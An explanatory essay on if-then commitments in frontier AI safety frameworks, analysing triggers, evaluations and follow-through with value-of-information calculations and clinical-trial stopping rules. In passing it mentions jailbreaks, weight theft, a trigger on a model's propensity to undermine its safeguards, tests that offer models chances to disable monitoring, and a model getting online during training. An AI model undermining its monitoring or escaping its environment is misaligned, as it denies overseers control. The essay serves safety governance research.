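# If-Then Commitments: Deciding in Advance What AI Research Findings Will Change

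## What an if-then commitment is and how it connects research to a decision

An if-then commitment is a promise, made before the evidence is in, to take a stated action if researchers make a stated finding. Most existing commitments come from companies that build advanced AI models and concern dangerous capabilities that a future model might have. If tests show that a model has one of these capabilities, the company promises to add protections and to hold the model back until they are ready.

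Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, worked through one example in detail in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy think tank. Few people know how to make a chemical or biological weapon that could kill on a large scale, and few of those want to. An AI model that could stand in for an expert adviser would make that knowledge available to anyone who could use the model. So a company or regulator might commit to the rule that if a model can guide a novice through building such a weapon, its developer may release it only in a form that reliably prevents even a determined user from getting that guidance, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not release or even store the model until it can.

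### The parts of the promise

The "if" half is the *trigger*. Karnofsky defines his with unusual precision, mostly in footnotes. The novice has a college education but no deep expertise, and has perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. The model's advice must give them a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10 percent. Karnofsky leaves open how much damage counts as catastrophic, but offers the toll of Covid-19 as one reference point. A trigger that depends on what a model can do is a *capability threshold*.

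An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. The ideal one here would give novices the model and ask them to make and release a weapon, while a control group tried the same with textbooks and search engines. Nobody can safely run that test, so researchers use substitutes. They can set volunteers laboratory tasks with a harmless organism that poses similar difficulties. They can also have a human expert play the part of a future model over a chat channel, and note where the advice helps most. The cheapest substitute is to ask the model itself chemistry and biology questions, which was the usual practice when Karnofsky wrote. If the model does badly on something much easier than the real task, it probably cannot do the real task. Doing well is weaker evidence that it can, because a model that answers exam questions may still be unable to help someone through months of laboratory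 work.

Somebody has to judge whether the results meet the trigger condition. This step is easy to overlook because the word "if" can make it seem automatic. At OpenAI, the internal Safety Advisory Group weighs a report on what the model can do alongside another on how well its protections work, according to the policy text in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

The "then" half is the *response*. In the example it consists of *safeguards*, measures that reduce the risk from a model, and Karnofsky asks for safeguards against two ways a model's good behaviour can fail. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users find patterns of dialogue, called jailbreaks, that get past the refusals. And a thief who copies the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can undo the refusal training altogether. If the safeguards are not ready, the response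 becomes a delay, which is a greater burden than the safeguards themselves.

The remaining part is the *decision-maker*, whoever can order the response. This may be a chief executive, a board or a government agency, and Karnofsky deliberately chose wording that fits any of them. It is rarely the researcher who ran the evaluation.

### Why a sound study can change nothing

Even a careful, honestly reported trial will probably not change any decisions if nobody has said beforehand what they would do with either result.

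Anthropic's documentation for Claude 3, a model released in 2024, describes a test in which the company compared people who answered harmful biology questions with the model's help against people who had only an internet search. Those with an unprotected version of the model were slightly more accurate and took less time. Those with the protected version did no better than people who only searched the internet. The slight gain in accuracy doesn't settle what to do with the model. Someone worried about weapons could treat it as a reason to hold the model back, and someone keen to sell the model could treat it as a reason to sell, without either of them misreading the data.

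Anthropic did have an answer, because it had already published thresholds. It concluded that the model's results fell below them, so the stricter safeguards were not required. But the example shows only a limited commitment. Anthropic concedes in the same document that strict pass-or-fail criteria were hard to define, so it had set a low bar, above which experts would discuss the results and read transcripts. If the model had cleared that bar, the immediate consequence would have been a discussion, which is still more than most studies can count on.

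### Where the idea came from

Anthropic published the first company policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), on 19 September 2023. "Scaling" means building ever more capable models. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* says the policy's most notable commitment is to pause scaling, or delay releasing new models, whenever the company's ability to build them exceeds its ability to make them safe. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* reports that ARC Evals, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and has since become METR, helped write the policy.

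A week later, the nonprofit METR explained the general idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which credits the researcher Paul Christiano with much of the content and Karnofsky with help on the framing. METR said a good policy should cover five things: observations that would indicate further scaling is unsafe, protections needed to contain the risk, procedures for catching early warning signs, readiness to pause, and accountability for all of it. These match the parts above fairly well, except that the judgement has no heading of its own.

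The term came from other people the following month. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) urged the major companies to lay out "if-then commitments" to cover the period until governments finished writing regulations. Karnofsky (2024) credits earlier work for the term and explains the idea at length, which the brief 2023 appeal did not do.

OpenAI followed Anthropic with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. At a summit in Seoul that May, sixteen developers promised to publish similar documents, which are commonly called *safety frameworks*. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) describes a safety framework as a risk management policy in which a company sets out how it will keep the risks of its most advanced systems to an acceptable level.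 Those systems are *frontier models*, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones of the day, so a frontier model of 2023 would be unremarkable now. By September 2026, *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) had collected the frameworks of twelve developers.

These documents contain more than if-then commitments. Zhu sorts their contents into nine categories, one of which covers only the consequence a developer must accept after a given result, separate from the threshold and the testing method. The separation is useful because a developer can write any one of these three well and the others badly.

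The promised consequences also differ greatly in strictness, so the if-then form by itself guarantees very little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment with contributors from more than 30 countries, compares frameworks as they stood around the end of 2025. Meta would stop developing a model that reached its top level of risk. OpenAI would halt further development at its Critical level until safeguards met a matching standard. NVIDIA's engineering teams would document the results for the two lowest risk scores.

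### What the promise is supposed to gain

METR pitched if-then commitments to people who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous. People can sign whether they expect the danger next year, and so expect the commitment to be triggered then, or think it will never come and expect to run only a few tests. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues made the same case to governments in a later version of their paper, which *Science* published in May 2024. They proposed rules that tighten automatically when AI reaches certain milestones and relax if progress slows, so nobody has to settle the timing question first.

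The agreement has a limit, because an if-then commitment also determines what happens until someone makes the finding, and under a scaling policy, development continues. *Taking control* (2023), an early attack on the approach, objected that companies could continue until auditors had clear evidence that a model already had dangerous capabilities. Bengio and colleagues favour if-then commitments but give a technical reason to take this objection seriously. Evaluations can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out, because a model that failed a test may succeed in a slightly different setting or after further training. They conclude that decisions based on such tests need large safety margins.

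Developers can respond by setting the trigger well below the level that worries them, and Karnofsky approves of such buffers. Karnofsky also concedes that people who think the risk is huge and imminent will probably never find the approach conservative enough. That seems right, because the two signatories agree about what a positive finding should lead to but still disagree about who has the burden of proof when test results are unclear.

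An if-then commitment gives the people who design evaluations a specific question to answer, which is how close a model is to the trigger. Without a commitment, a team that studies a model's knowledge of biology can report a score on any set of questions it likes. Once the trigger is set, the team can run an expensive trial that bears directly on whether the model is near it, and build cheap tests that approximate the trial.

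Karnofsky's other argument is that if-then commitments help companies prepare safeguards in time. Strong safeguards take long to build, and a company that has named the capability that will require them can estimate when it will arrive and work backwards from that date. Anthropic's experience gives some support to this argument, and less to the hope that thresholds would create agreement about risk. When Anthropic (2026) announced a rewritten RSP, it reported that the old one had, over two and a half years, pushed it to develop better classifiers, which are filters that screen what users ask and what the model answers. It first switched on its stricter set of safeguards, ASL-3, in May 2025. This is a company's account of its own conduct, and nobody can say what it would have built without the policy. Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would help to persuade other companies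 and governments that the risk was real. For the most part this did not happen, because models came close to the thresholds without anyone being able to say whether they had passed them.

METR also hoped that voluntary policies would give everyone practice for regulation, while saying that it did not expect voluntary promises to contain the risk on their own.

### Forecasts, rules and good intentions

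Several other kinds of statement appear in the same documents and resemble if-then commitments.

A forecast, such as "Models will be able to do this within three years," does not oblige anyone to act if it comes true. It can help a company prepare for the trigger in its if-then commitment, but it cannot replace the promise about what the company will do when that trigger is met.

An unconditional rule applies whatever anyone finds. For example, in 2023 a group of AI companies promised the White House that they would arrange red-teaming, in which specialists try to make a model misbehave, and would draw on independent experts for all major public releases of new models within scope. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) uses that wording as one of its criteria. Red-teaming produces evidence, but the promise does not specify what a company will do with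 it.

A statement of intent has an aim but no trigger. Anthropic's 2026 Frontier Safety Roadmap, for example, lists goals such as finding a method of attacking the company's own systems that outperforms the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic calls these public goals rather than hard commitments and says it will grade its own progress. If it misses a goal, readers will know, but no particular action follows.

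Real frameworks often fall in between. Google DeepMind's first framework named the capability levels that would matter and listed possible safeguards, but did not say which safeguards went with which level. The company would decide case by case, and planned to match safeguards to levels later. If a researcher had shown that a Google model had reached one of those levels, the company would have discussed what to do, but it had not committed in advance to any particular response.

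### From finding to action

For a finding to change what a developer does, each of the following has to happen, and any of them can fail.

1. **The promiser states the trigger and the response in advance, in words that others can apply.** Anthropic's first policy turned partly on whether a model would "substantially increase" the risk of catastrophic misuse. As the Federation of American Scientists pointed out, reasonable people will differ over what that means.
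2. **Researchers run an evaluation that could produce the finding, and finish it in time.** Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial on biological risk, and reports that such studies take long enough for more powerful models to be available by the end.
3. **Someone with the authority to judge sees the result and decides whether it meets the trigger.** In a voluntary framework that person usually works for the developer, which has money riding on the answer.
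4. **The response is something the developer is able to do.** Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research institute, in which the highest standard of security for model weights is "currently not possible".
5. **The decision-maker carries out the response when it hurts.** Some frameworks contain an escape clause. OpenAI, for instance, may adjust the safeguards it requires if it can confirm that a rival has released a comparably dangerous model without them.
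6. **The promise is still in force when the finding arrives.** In 2023 Anthropic required its board to approve any change to the RSP, which makes a change slower but leaves the power to make it with the company that gave the promise.

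## How a promised response changes what an experiment is worth

Each point where a finding can fail to lead to action makes the evaluation that produced it less useful. Decision analysis, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, provides a way to calculate how much less.

### The value of information

The *value of information* from a study is how much better someone can expect a decision to turn out if they have the result before deciding. Ronald Howard, who helped to found decision analysis, explained the idea in 1966 with the example of a construction company preparing a sealed bid. The most the company should pay to learn the lowest rival bid is the extra profit it expects to make from knowing it.

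Howard's company learns the truth exactly, but most studies give only noisy evidence. The *expected value of sample information* (EVSI) measures what such a study is worth before anyone runs it. The classic treatment is Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961, reissued 2000).

To find the EVSI, an analyst first picks the action that looks best on present knowledge and notes its expected loss. The analyst then goes through each result the study might produce, picks the action that would look best after that result, and averages the expected losses, giving likelier results more weight. The EVSI is the first figure minus the second:

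EVSI = minₐ E[L(a, θ)] − Eₓ[ minₐ E[L(a, θ) | x] ]

The action is a, the unknown fact is θ, and L(a, θ) is the loss from taking action a when the fact is θ. The study's result is x, and E means an average weighted by probability. The two terms differ only in when the decision-maker chooses. In the first, they choose one action for all cases before seeing x, and in the second they choose after seeing it. If the same action is best after every possible result, the two terms are equal and the study is worth zero.

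Information "only has value if it changes the decision", as Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021) write in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*. Their example is a plan to halve the fine-particle pollution from traffic. Their model predicts that the plan would avert about 375 strokes a year, though anything from about 120 to 800 is plausible. The authority will go ahead only if it expects the plan to avert more than 500, so on present evidence it does nothing. If perfect research put the true figure at 450, the authority would still do nothing, and the more precise estimate would have gained it nothing. If the figure were 650, the authority would act, and the gain would be the 150 strokes above its minimum.

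That zero belongs to one decision only. A neighbouring city that acts at 400 would find the 450 very useful.

### One test, several developers

Suppose a developer has trained a model that has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous and is released without safeguards, the harm is 100. Safeguards cost 10 and prevent all of the harm. A test flags 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of safe ones.

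The test is very informative. Among 100 such models, 20 would be dangerous and 80 safe. The test would flag 18 of the dangerous ones and 8 of the safe ones, so 18 of the 26 flagged models, or about 69 percent, would be dangerous. Of the 74 models that pass, 2 would be dangerous, which is less than 3 percent.

If a developer releases every model without safeguards, whatever the test shows, 20 models in 100 each do harm of 100, so the average loss is 20 per model. The loss would be the same without the test, so neither this test nor a perfect one would be worth anything to that developer.

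A second developer has promised to add safeguards to every flagged model, and always does. For 100 models, it pays 10 for each of the 26 flagged ones, or 260, and suffers harm of 200 from the 2 dangerous models that the test missed. The total is 460, or 4.6 per model, so the same test saves 15.4 per model for this developer.

Developers do not always keep promises. The *follow-through probability*, q, is the chance that the developer carries out the promised response once a model has met the trigger. The average loss is 2 from dangerous models that the test missed, plus either 2.6 for safeguards if the developer follows through or 18 from flagged but unprotected models if it doesn't.

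Expected loss = 2 + 2.6q + 18(1 − q) = 20 − 15.4q

So the value of the test is 15.4q, which is proportional to how often the developer keeps its promise. A developer that keeps its promise half the time gets half the value, or 7.7. If researchers improve the test so that it catches 99 percent of dangerous models instead of 90, that developer's value rises to 8.5. Raising q from 0.5 to 0.6 with the original test increases it more, to 9.2.

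The test also costs money to run. Jackson and colleagues subtract a study's cost from its EVSI to get the *expected net benefit of sampling*. If the test costs 3 per model, it pays for itself only when q is above about 0.2. Below that, even a well-run evaluation is a waste of money. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise argues that the practical value of a dangerous-capability evaluation depends on whether it informs the decision to deploy, and that other priorities may override an accurate result.

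### What health economists already know about follow-through

Health economists ran into this problem long before AI developers did. A trial may show that a treatment works, and doctors may go on prescribing the old one. Yet standard value-of-information methods assume that everyone takes up the better treatment completely and at once, as Heggie, Boyd and colleagues (2024) point out in *What methods are currently available for incorporating implementation considerations*, a review of 42 studies. Researchers have proposed various corrections. The one closest to follow-through probability comes from Heath (2021), in *Calculating Expected Value of Sample Information Adjusting for Imperfect Implementation*:

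Adjusted EVSI = Eₓ[ Σ m(d | x) · E[NB(d) | x] ] − Σ m(d) · E[NB(d)]

In this formula, d is a treatment and NB(d) is its net benefit, the money value of its health gains minus its costs. The share of patients who get the treatment today is m(d), and the share who would get it after result x is m(d | x). The sums run over all the treatments. The "min" is gone because Heath no longer assumes that people pick the best option, and instead asks what they will actually do after each result. For the AI developer, the share that matters is the chance of adding safeguards after a positive test. With q there and zero everywhere else, the formula gives 15.4q again.

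Heath's example shows how quickly reluctance reduces the value of evidence. A new treatment is better than standard care by an average of $5,600 per patient, but it has only a 57 percent chance of being the better choice, and doctors who worry about side effects do not use it. Heath assumes that they start to adopt it once that chance passes 60 percent, and that use then rises linearly to full adoption at 100 percent.

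A developer with the same temperament would respond to a flagged model, which has a 69 percent chance of being dangerous, only about 23 percent of the time. Because it waits for something close to proof, the test would be worth 3.6 to it instead of 15.4. The burden of safeguards is a tenth of the harm they prevent, so this reluctance would be a mistake whenever the chance of danger is above 10 percent.

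Heath also compared three studies that might inform the doctors. The smallest, which would follow 60 patients and count side effects, was worth about $6,000 per patient, while a randomised trial of effectiveness with 400 patients was worth less than $1,800. In Heath's model the side effects are both expensive and poorly known, so learning how common they are is more likely to change the doctors' choice. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) similarly recommends that AI safety evaluators start from the decision the result will inform and then design the test.

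### When the promise adds something

The developer in the example could instead skip the test and add safeguards to every model, at a cost of 10 each time. The conditional promise does better only if 20 − 15.4q is less than 10, which requires q to be above about 0.65. A developer that keeps its promise three times in five would therefore do better to skip the evaluation and always use the safeguards.

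This comparison slightly overstates the case for the blanket rule because it assumes the developer always keeps that promise. If the developer broke both promises equally often, the conditional one would save more at every level of follow-through, 15.4q against 10q. The blanket rule does have a practical advantage, because outsiders can ask whether the safeguards are on without anyone having to interpret a test result first.

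What about a developer that would choose well without any promise? With no test it protects every model, since 10 is less than 20. With the test it protects only the flagged ones, and its loss falls from 10 to 4.6. The test is worth 5.4 to this developer and the promise adds nothing, because the developer would have done the same thing anyway. (A promise may still help it to prepare, or tell others what to expect, but neither benefit is in the calculation.)

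The 15.4 that the test saves when a careless developer keeps its promise therefore has two parts. Ten comes from getting the developer to respond to the danger at all, which it could have done without new evidence. Only 5.4 comes from knowing which models need protection. In 2008, in work that Heggie and colleagues treat as the starting point of the field, Fenwick and co-authors distinguished the value of better information in medicine from the value of getting people to act on what they already know. If the second is larger, as it is here, another round of testing is a questionable use of extra money.

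Most of the harm would fall on other people, so whether real developers choose well depends partly on how much of it they count. Suppose a developer counts only part of it.

- If it counts more than half the harm, it protects every model even without a test.
- If it counts between about 14 percent and half, it leaves models unprotected by default but adds safeguards after a positive result, whether or not it has promised to.
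- If it counts less than about 14 percent, it ignores a positive result unless something holds it to its word.

So publishing a good test is enough for developers in a fairly wide middle range of concern about the harm. The promise changes what a developer does only when the developer cares very little about the harm, and such a developer also has the most reason to break the promise.

### When keeping the promise makes things worse

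Now suppose the promised response causes a loss of 80 instead of 10, perhaps because it involves a long delay or a level of security that means rebuilding the company's data centres. A developer that keeps its promise loses 80 on each of the 26 flagged models in 100, and still suffers the harm of 200 from each of the 2 dangerous models that the test missed. Its average loss is 24.8 per model, which is worse than the 20 it would have lost by ignoring the test. If q is the probability that the developer keeps its promise, the average loss is 20 + 4.8q, so more follow-through now increases the loss.

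| What the developer does | Expected loss if the response costs 10 | Expected loss if the response costs 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Never responds | 20 | 20 |
| Responds for every model | 10 | 80 |
| Responds after a positive test, promise kept half the time | 12.3 | 21.4 |
| Responds after a positive test, promise always kept | 4.6 | 22.8 |
| Picks the better action after each result | 4.6 | 20 |
| Picks the better action with a perfect test | 2 | 16 |

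A flagged model has an expected harm of only 69, which is less than the 80 given up to prevent it, so someone free to choose would carry on. Free evidence can never hurt such a person, who can simply disregard it. A basic theorem in the lecture slides *Sequential Decisions* goes further. If a free experiment might change your final decision, waiting for it is strictly better than deciding now. The theorem relies on a freedom to choose that a promiser has given up, so a test can have negative value for a promiser.

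In the example, responding only to flagged models is the best policy when the response costs between about 3 and 69. Below that range the developer should apply the response to every model, and above it a positive result is too weak to justify the expense. If the test flagged only 1 percent of safe models instead of 10, a flagged model would be dangerous 96 percent of the time, and the promised response that costs 80 would become worthwhile, bringing the loss down to 17. The more a response costs, the fewer false alarms its test can have, though a crude quiz can be reason enough to add a cheap filter.

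Supporters of strict commitments can answer that the harm they have in mind is far more than 100. If it is 1,000, keeping the expensive promise cuts the expected loss from 200 to about 41, and the objection no longer holds. That is a fair reply, but the case for a costly response then depends on an estimate of the harm, which people disagree about as much as they do about timing. Karnofsky acknowledges in his paper for the Carnegie Endowment that the wisdom of any if-then commitment depends on the specifics of the risk. He then assumes, for the sake of discussion, that some version of his weapons example has benefits greater than its costs.

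### Evidence that the rule did not foresee

This section has so far treated the test as the only evidence, but in practice other evidence turns up. Suppose a model passes, and a month later an outside researcher reports that users are getting dangerous help from it by a method the test didn't cover. A commitment that mentions only the test wouldn't require the developer to do anything about the report.

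A developer using its own judgement would ask how strong the report is as evidence. After a model passes, the odds that it is dangerous are 1 to 36, and safeguards that cost 10 become worthwhile when the odds reach 1 to 9. So the report should change the decision if it is more than four times as likely to appear when a model is dangerous as when it is safe. A competent demonstration should easily meet that standard.

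Surprises can also suggest that a flagged model is safer than it seemed. It may turn out to have memorised the test questions during training, which would make its high score weaker evidence of danger. But the odds of danger after a positive test are 9 to 4. Lowering them to 1 to 9 would take new evidence about 20 times as likely to come from a safe model as from a dangerous one, and a suspicion that the score is a bit inflated is much weaker than that.

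Circumstances also change after the test. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that a deployment assessed under restricted access may carry different risks once the developer connects it to more powerful tools or offers it to different users. The old result is still accurate, but only for the deployment as it was tested.

Judging case by case, as Google DeepMind's first framework allowed, lets a developer take all of this into account. But nobody can then work out q beforehand, so a researcher planning a study can't tell which result would change anything. The people who interpret the result may also be under pressure to reach a particular conclusion.

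However, a commitment does not have to be equally rigid in both directions. The developer can bind itself to add safeguards after a positive test and stay free to add them after a negative one. When safeguards cost little compared with the harm, the developer loses very little flexibility this way, because evidence strong enough to justify waiving them will be rare. If it still wants the option of a waiver, it can specify in advance what evidence would justify one and who would decide. The argument is much weaker for a response that costs 80, where the loss of flexibility is a serious objection.

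### Stopping rules in clinical trials

Medical researchers have for decades committed to decision rules before the data arrive. In a long drug trial, a data monitoring committee of outside experts reviews the results as they accumulate and advises the sponsor to continue, change or stop the trial. Early results fluctuate, and the more often people look, the more likely they are to see a useless drug appear effective by chance. To avoid stopping a trial because of such a result, planners decide in advance how large the benefit must be at each look to justify stopping.

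According to 2006 guidance from the FDA, the American drug regulator, a committee will usually recommend stopping a trial when the results cross a boundary, but "it is not obligated to do so". The FDA wants the committee to use its judgement, because a drug may be working very well while a worrying side effect is starting to appear. Stopping for success *before* the results reach the boundary does more damage than continuing past it, because the trial loses its guarantee against false positives and the results become hard to interpret.

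FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft revision of older guidance, says it is usually appropriate to demand less proof to stop a trial for harm than to stop it for benefit. Tyson, Pedroza and colleagues (2016), in *Stopping guidelines for an effectiveness trial*, agree that this is prudent but warn that early signs of harm also tend to be exaggerated. If a committee wrongly condemns a good treatment, many later patients go without it. This is the same trade-off as for the response that costs 80.

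No set of stopping rules can cover every circumstance, Tyson and colleagues write, but they also complain that many trial protocols use this latitude badly and never specify what mix of benefits and hazards would justify stopping. To catch dangers that nobody listed, the FDA advises giving the committee summaries of all adverse events in each treatment group. Heart attacks are common among diabetics, so a single one in a trial of a diabetes drug means little, but a growing gap between the groups would be alarming even if the protocol never mentioned heart attacks. When relevant news arrives from outside the trial, only people who have not seen the interim results should generally propose changes, unless safety is at stake. An AI developer could do the same by withholding the latest model's scores from whoever proposes changes to a trigger.

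*SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline on writing trial protocols, also recommends stating who will see the interim results and who makes the final decision to stop the trial. AI safety frameworks could borrow this practice.

The recent WOMAN-2 trial tested a drug against heavy bleeding after childbirth. Its statistical plan, *Tranexamic acid for the prevention of postpartum bleeding in women with anaemia*, required two conditions to be met before results could be revealed early. The first was proof beyond reasonable doubt of benefit or harm, which would generally mean a difference of at least three standard errors. The second was that the results would be expected to substantially change what doctors prescribe.

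The comparison with drug trials is limited because AI evaluators rarely know how often a dangerous model would pass their tests. A trial statistician can calculate how often a useless drug would cross the boundary by luck, because the statistician knows how much results vary when a drug does nothing. A developer doing the earlier calculation for a real model would have to guess the 90 percent and 10 percent figures, as well as the harm.

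## Writing the trigger so that a finding can meet it

The calculations so far depend on the assumption that people can agree on what a dangerous model is. A real safety framework has to define this in the wording of its trigger. If the wording is too vague, nobody can tell whether a finding meets the trigger, however good the study is.

### What a trigger can refer to

Most triggers are capability thresholds, but developers have attached responses to other kinds of findings too. The wordings below come from the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). OpenAI's wording may change, because the company was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

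| What the trigger refers to | A real wording | A study that could bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| A capability | OpenAI: the model can develop zero-day exploits "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention" | Let the model attack well-defended systems, with their owners' consent, and count the new flaws it exploits alone |
| Help to a malicious user | OpenAI: "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices making known biological or chemical threats | A randomised trial of novices with and without the model |
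| An estimated level of risk | Anthropic: "the absolute level of risk being imposed industry-wide" by models like its own is high | A risk model covering attackers, their chances of success and the damage |
| An observed behaviour | OpenAI: "ability and propensity for the model to act to undermine safeguards placed on it" | Give the model chances to disable its monitoring, and read the logs of its ordinary work |
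| The pace of progress | OpenAI: a new generation of model "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024" | Measure successive models on the same scale and look for acceleration |
| A forecast | OpenAI: models that "are forecasted to reach Critical capability" | Extrapolate from earlier models, and check how past forecasts turned out |

(A zero-day exploit is an attack on a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.)

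Incidents are the easiest findings to recognise, because nobody has to interpret a test score first. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) that OpenAI now trains its frontier models without internet access, and that a training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has got online. But waiting for an incident only makes sense if the world can tolerate the first one, which may be true of a model that gets online for a moment but isn't true of a pandemic.

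Companies also cite incidents and capabilities together. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons why the company's work on safeguards had become more urgent. One was a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The other was preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. An outsider can't tell from this what either finding alone would have led to.

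No test of a single model could establish that the risk from the whole industry is high. Someone would have to estimate how many people might attempt an attack, how much the models would help them, and how much damage they would do. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, suggests basing such estimates on expert panels, experienced forecasters and the record of past attacks. If Anthropic concludes that the industry-wide risk is high, and defends going ahead partly on the grounds that its own models add little to it, its promised response is to publish further analysis, covering its competitors and the benefits of continuing.

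A pace trigger comes late. OpenAI calls its version a "lagging indicator", and the speed-up has to last several months to count. Its example of a fast generation takes four weeks, so the company could have three new generations before anyone established that the trigger had been met. A trigger based on a forecast avoids the delay, but people may dispute whether to trust the forecaster. Anthropic's pace trigger can be met either way, because it counts a doubling that the company observes or expects.

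### Which capabilities deserve a trigger

Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, calls a capability threshold in an if-then commitment a *tripwire*, and proposes five criteria for choosing one:

1. There is a plausible threat model. If a model with the capability were widely available without special safeguards, it would add to the risks that society already faces.
2. The safeguards may be hard to build. When a quick and cheap measure would do, a developer can simply adopt it as soon as the risk looks plausible, and has no need of a conditional promise.
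3. The potential damage is very high. Karnofsky looked for a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing over $10 billion.
4. The description can guide the design of a *limit eval*, meaning the hardest relevant evaluation that anyone could run within a year or so.
5. The capability might emerge relatively soon.

The damage estimate has to account for how society would react. A model that is very good at fraud might do less harm than first expected, because banks would improve their fraud detection after the early cases.

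Karnofsky then sketches six candidate tripwires. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern cyberattacks, one concerns persuasion, and one concerns the automation of AI research. He presents them as a starting point and concedes that the case for the two cyber tripwires is probably weaker than for some of the others.

OpenAI's five criteria require a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The two lists look alike but lead to different commitments. Karnofsky's list includes persuasion, with the cost of changing one vote as a fairly concrete measure. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025 because it did not fit the criteria, and deals with it through usage rules. So if a researcher found that a model could change votes at a tenth of the cost of television advertising, the finding would bear directly on Karnofsky's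 tripwire but on no capability threshold in OpenAI's framework. Commitments also differ on cybersecurity, since OpenAI has thresholds for it but Anthropic's July 2026 table of thresholds does not include it.

### Rewriting a vague trigger

Google DeepMind's first framework had a threshold for models capable of "significantly enabling a non-expert to develop known biothreats" that could increase the person's ability to cause severe harm "compared to other means". Karnofsky quotes it as one of several company wordings that leave a lot of room for interpretation. (Google DeepMind (2025) has since sharpened its definitions.)

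Anyone designing a study around that sentence would have to guess how much help counts as significant, what the other means are, who the non-expert is, and how much they can spend. The sentence also leaves out how certain the result must be, which test to use, who decides, and by when.

The easiest way to start writing a trigger is to specify the person. Karnofsky's earlier paper for the Carnegie Endowment has a suitable example, a novice with about $50,000 and six months to spend. Many current triggers are less specific. Anthropic's describes people with "basic technical backgrounds" but doesn't give them a budget or deadline.

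Karnofsky's figure of a more than 10 percent chance of success can replace "significantly", but the trigger also needs a control group. If 9 percent of novices would succeed with a search engine, a model that raised that to 11 percent would meet the trigger while adding only 2 percentage points. The control group's tools matter too. OpenAI fixed its baseline at the tools available in 2021. If the control group could instead use last year's best model, each new model might add too little to meet the trigger, even if together the models had made the task far easier.

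Karnofsky's limit eval tests whether a model can guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that did well might still not help a real attacker, but there would be no practical way left to find out. Karnofsky argues that the developer should then assume a strong possibility of danger and act.

Then the trigger has to specify how sure the result must be. Suppose 50 volunteers get the model. If the true success rate were exactly 10 percent, five would succeed on average. By luck alone, one or none would succeed about 3 percent of the time, and ten or more about 2 percent of the time. One success or none can therefore reasonably be treated as ruling out a rate above 10 percent, and ten or more as demonstrating it. Anything from two to nine leaves the question open, and the version below counts those results as meeting the trigger.

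With a judge and a date added, the whole thing might read:

> Before releasing a model, the developer will have an outside laboratory run a trial with 100 people who have a college education but no specialist training. Each gets $50,000 and six months to complete a set task that uses a harmless organism and that independent biologists consider as hard as making the weapon. Half get the model with its refusal training removed, and the other half, the control group, get only the tools available in 2021. The trigger is met if at least two people in the model group succeed and more people succeed in that group than in the control group. The laboratory will decide whether the trigger is met within a month of the end of the trial, and the developer will not release the model before then.

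This version is much longer than the original and much less comfortable for a developer. It is also expensive, as the volunteers' budgets alone could total $5 million, and six months is a long time to hold back a model. The biologists also still have to judge whether the harmless task is as hard as the dangerous one. But a researcher could read it and know what to measure, and two people who disagree about AI risk could agree from the results on whether the trigger had been met.

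### How much proof to ask for

Two successes out of 50 may seem like thin grounds for holding back a product. Whether they are depends on what the response costs.

Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, H the harm to expect if it is dangerous and nobody responds, and C the cost of the response. Doing nothing has an expected loss of p × H. If the response prevents all the harm, responding has a loss of C. The developer should therefore respond when

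p > C / H

This is the break-even rule. It gives the 10 percent in the earlier example, where the safeguards cost 10 and the harm is 100. If the response prevents only part of the harm, H is that part alone, and the required probability goes up.

For a more realistic scale, suppose a dangerous model would have a 5 percent chance of leading to a $100 billion catastrophe. Then H is $5 billion. A delay that costs $1 billion is worthwhile once the probability of danger passes 20 percent, and a filter that costs $50 million is worthwhile once it passes 1 percent. Karnofsky likewise argues that the less it costs to reduce a risk, the less anyone needs to establish that the risk is likely or large. A developer that waits until it is 95 percent sure is acting as if the response cost 95 percent as much as the harm, and it is hard to think of a safeguard against a pandemic that would cost that much.

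A result that luck would produce 3 percent of the time does not mean there is a 3 percent chance of danger. To get p from the trial's result, the developer also needs a view of how likely danger was before the trial. People differ widely on that, which may be why developers tend to express the standard of proof in words.

The two main versions of the commitment are to act once someone has shown that the model is dangerous, and to act unless someone has ruled that out. In the trial above, the first takes effect at ten successes and the second at two. If five volunteers succeed, a developer who made the second commitment adds safeguards, while one who made the first releases the model as it is, even though both have the same evidence.

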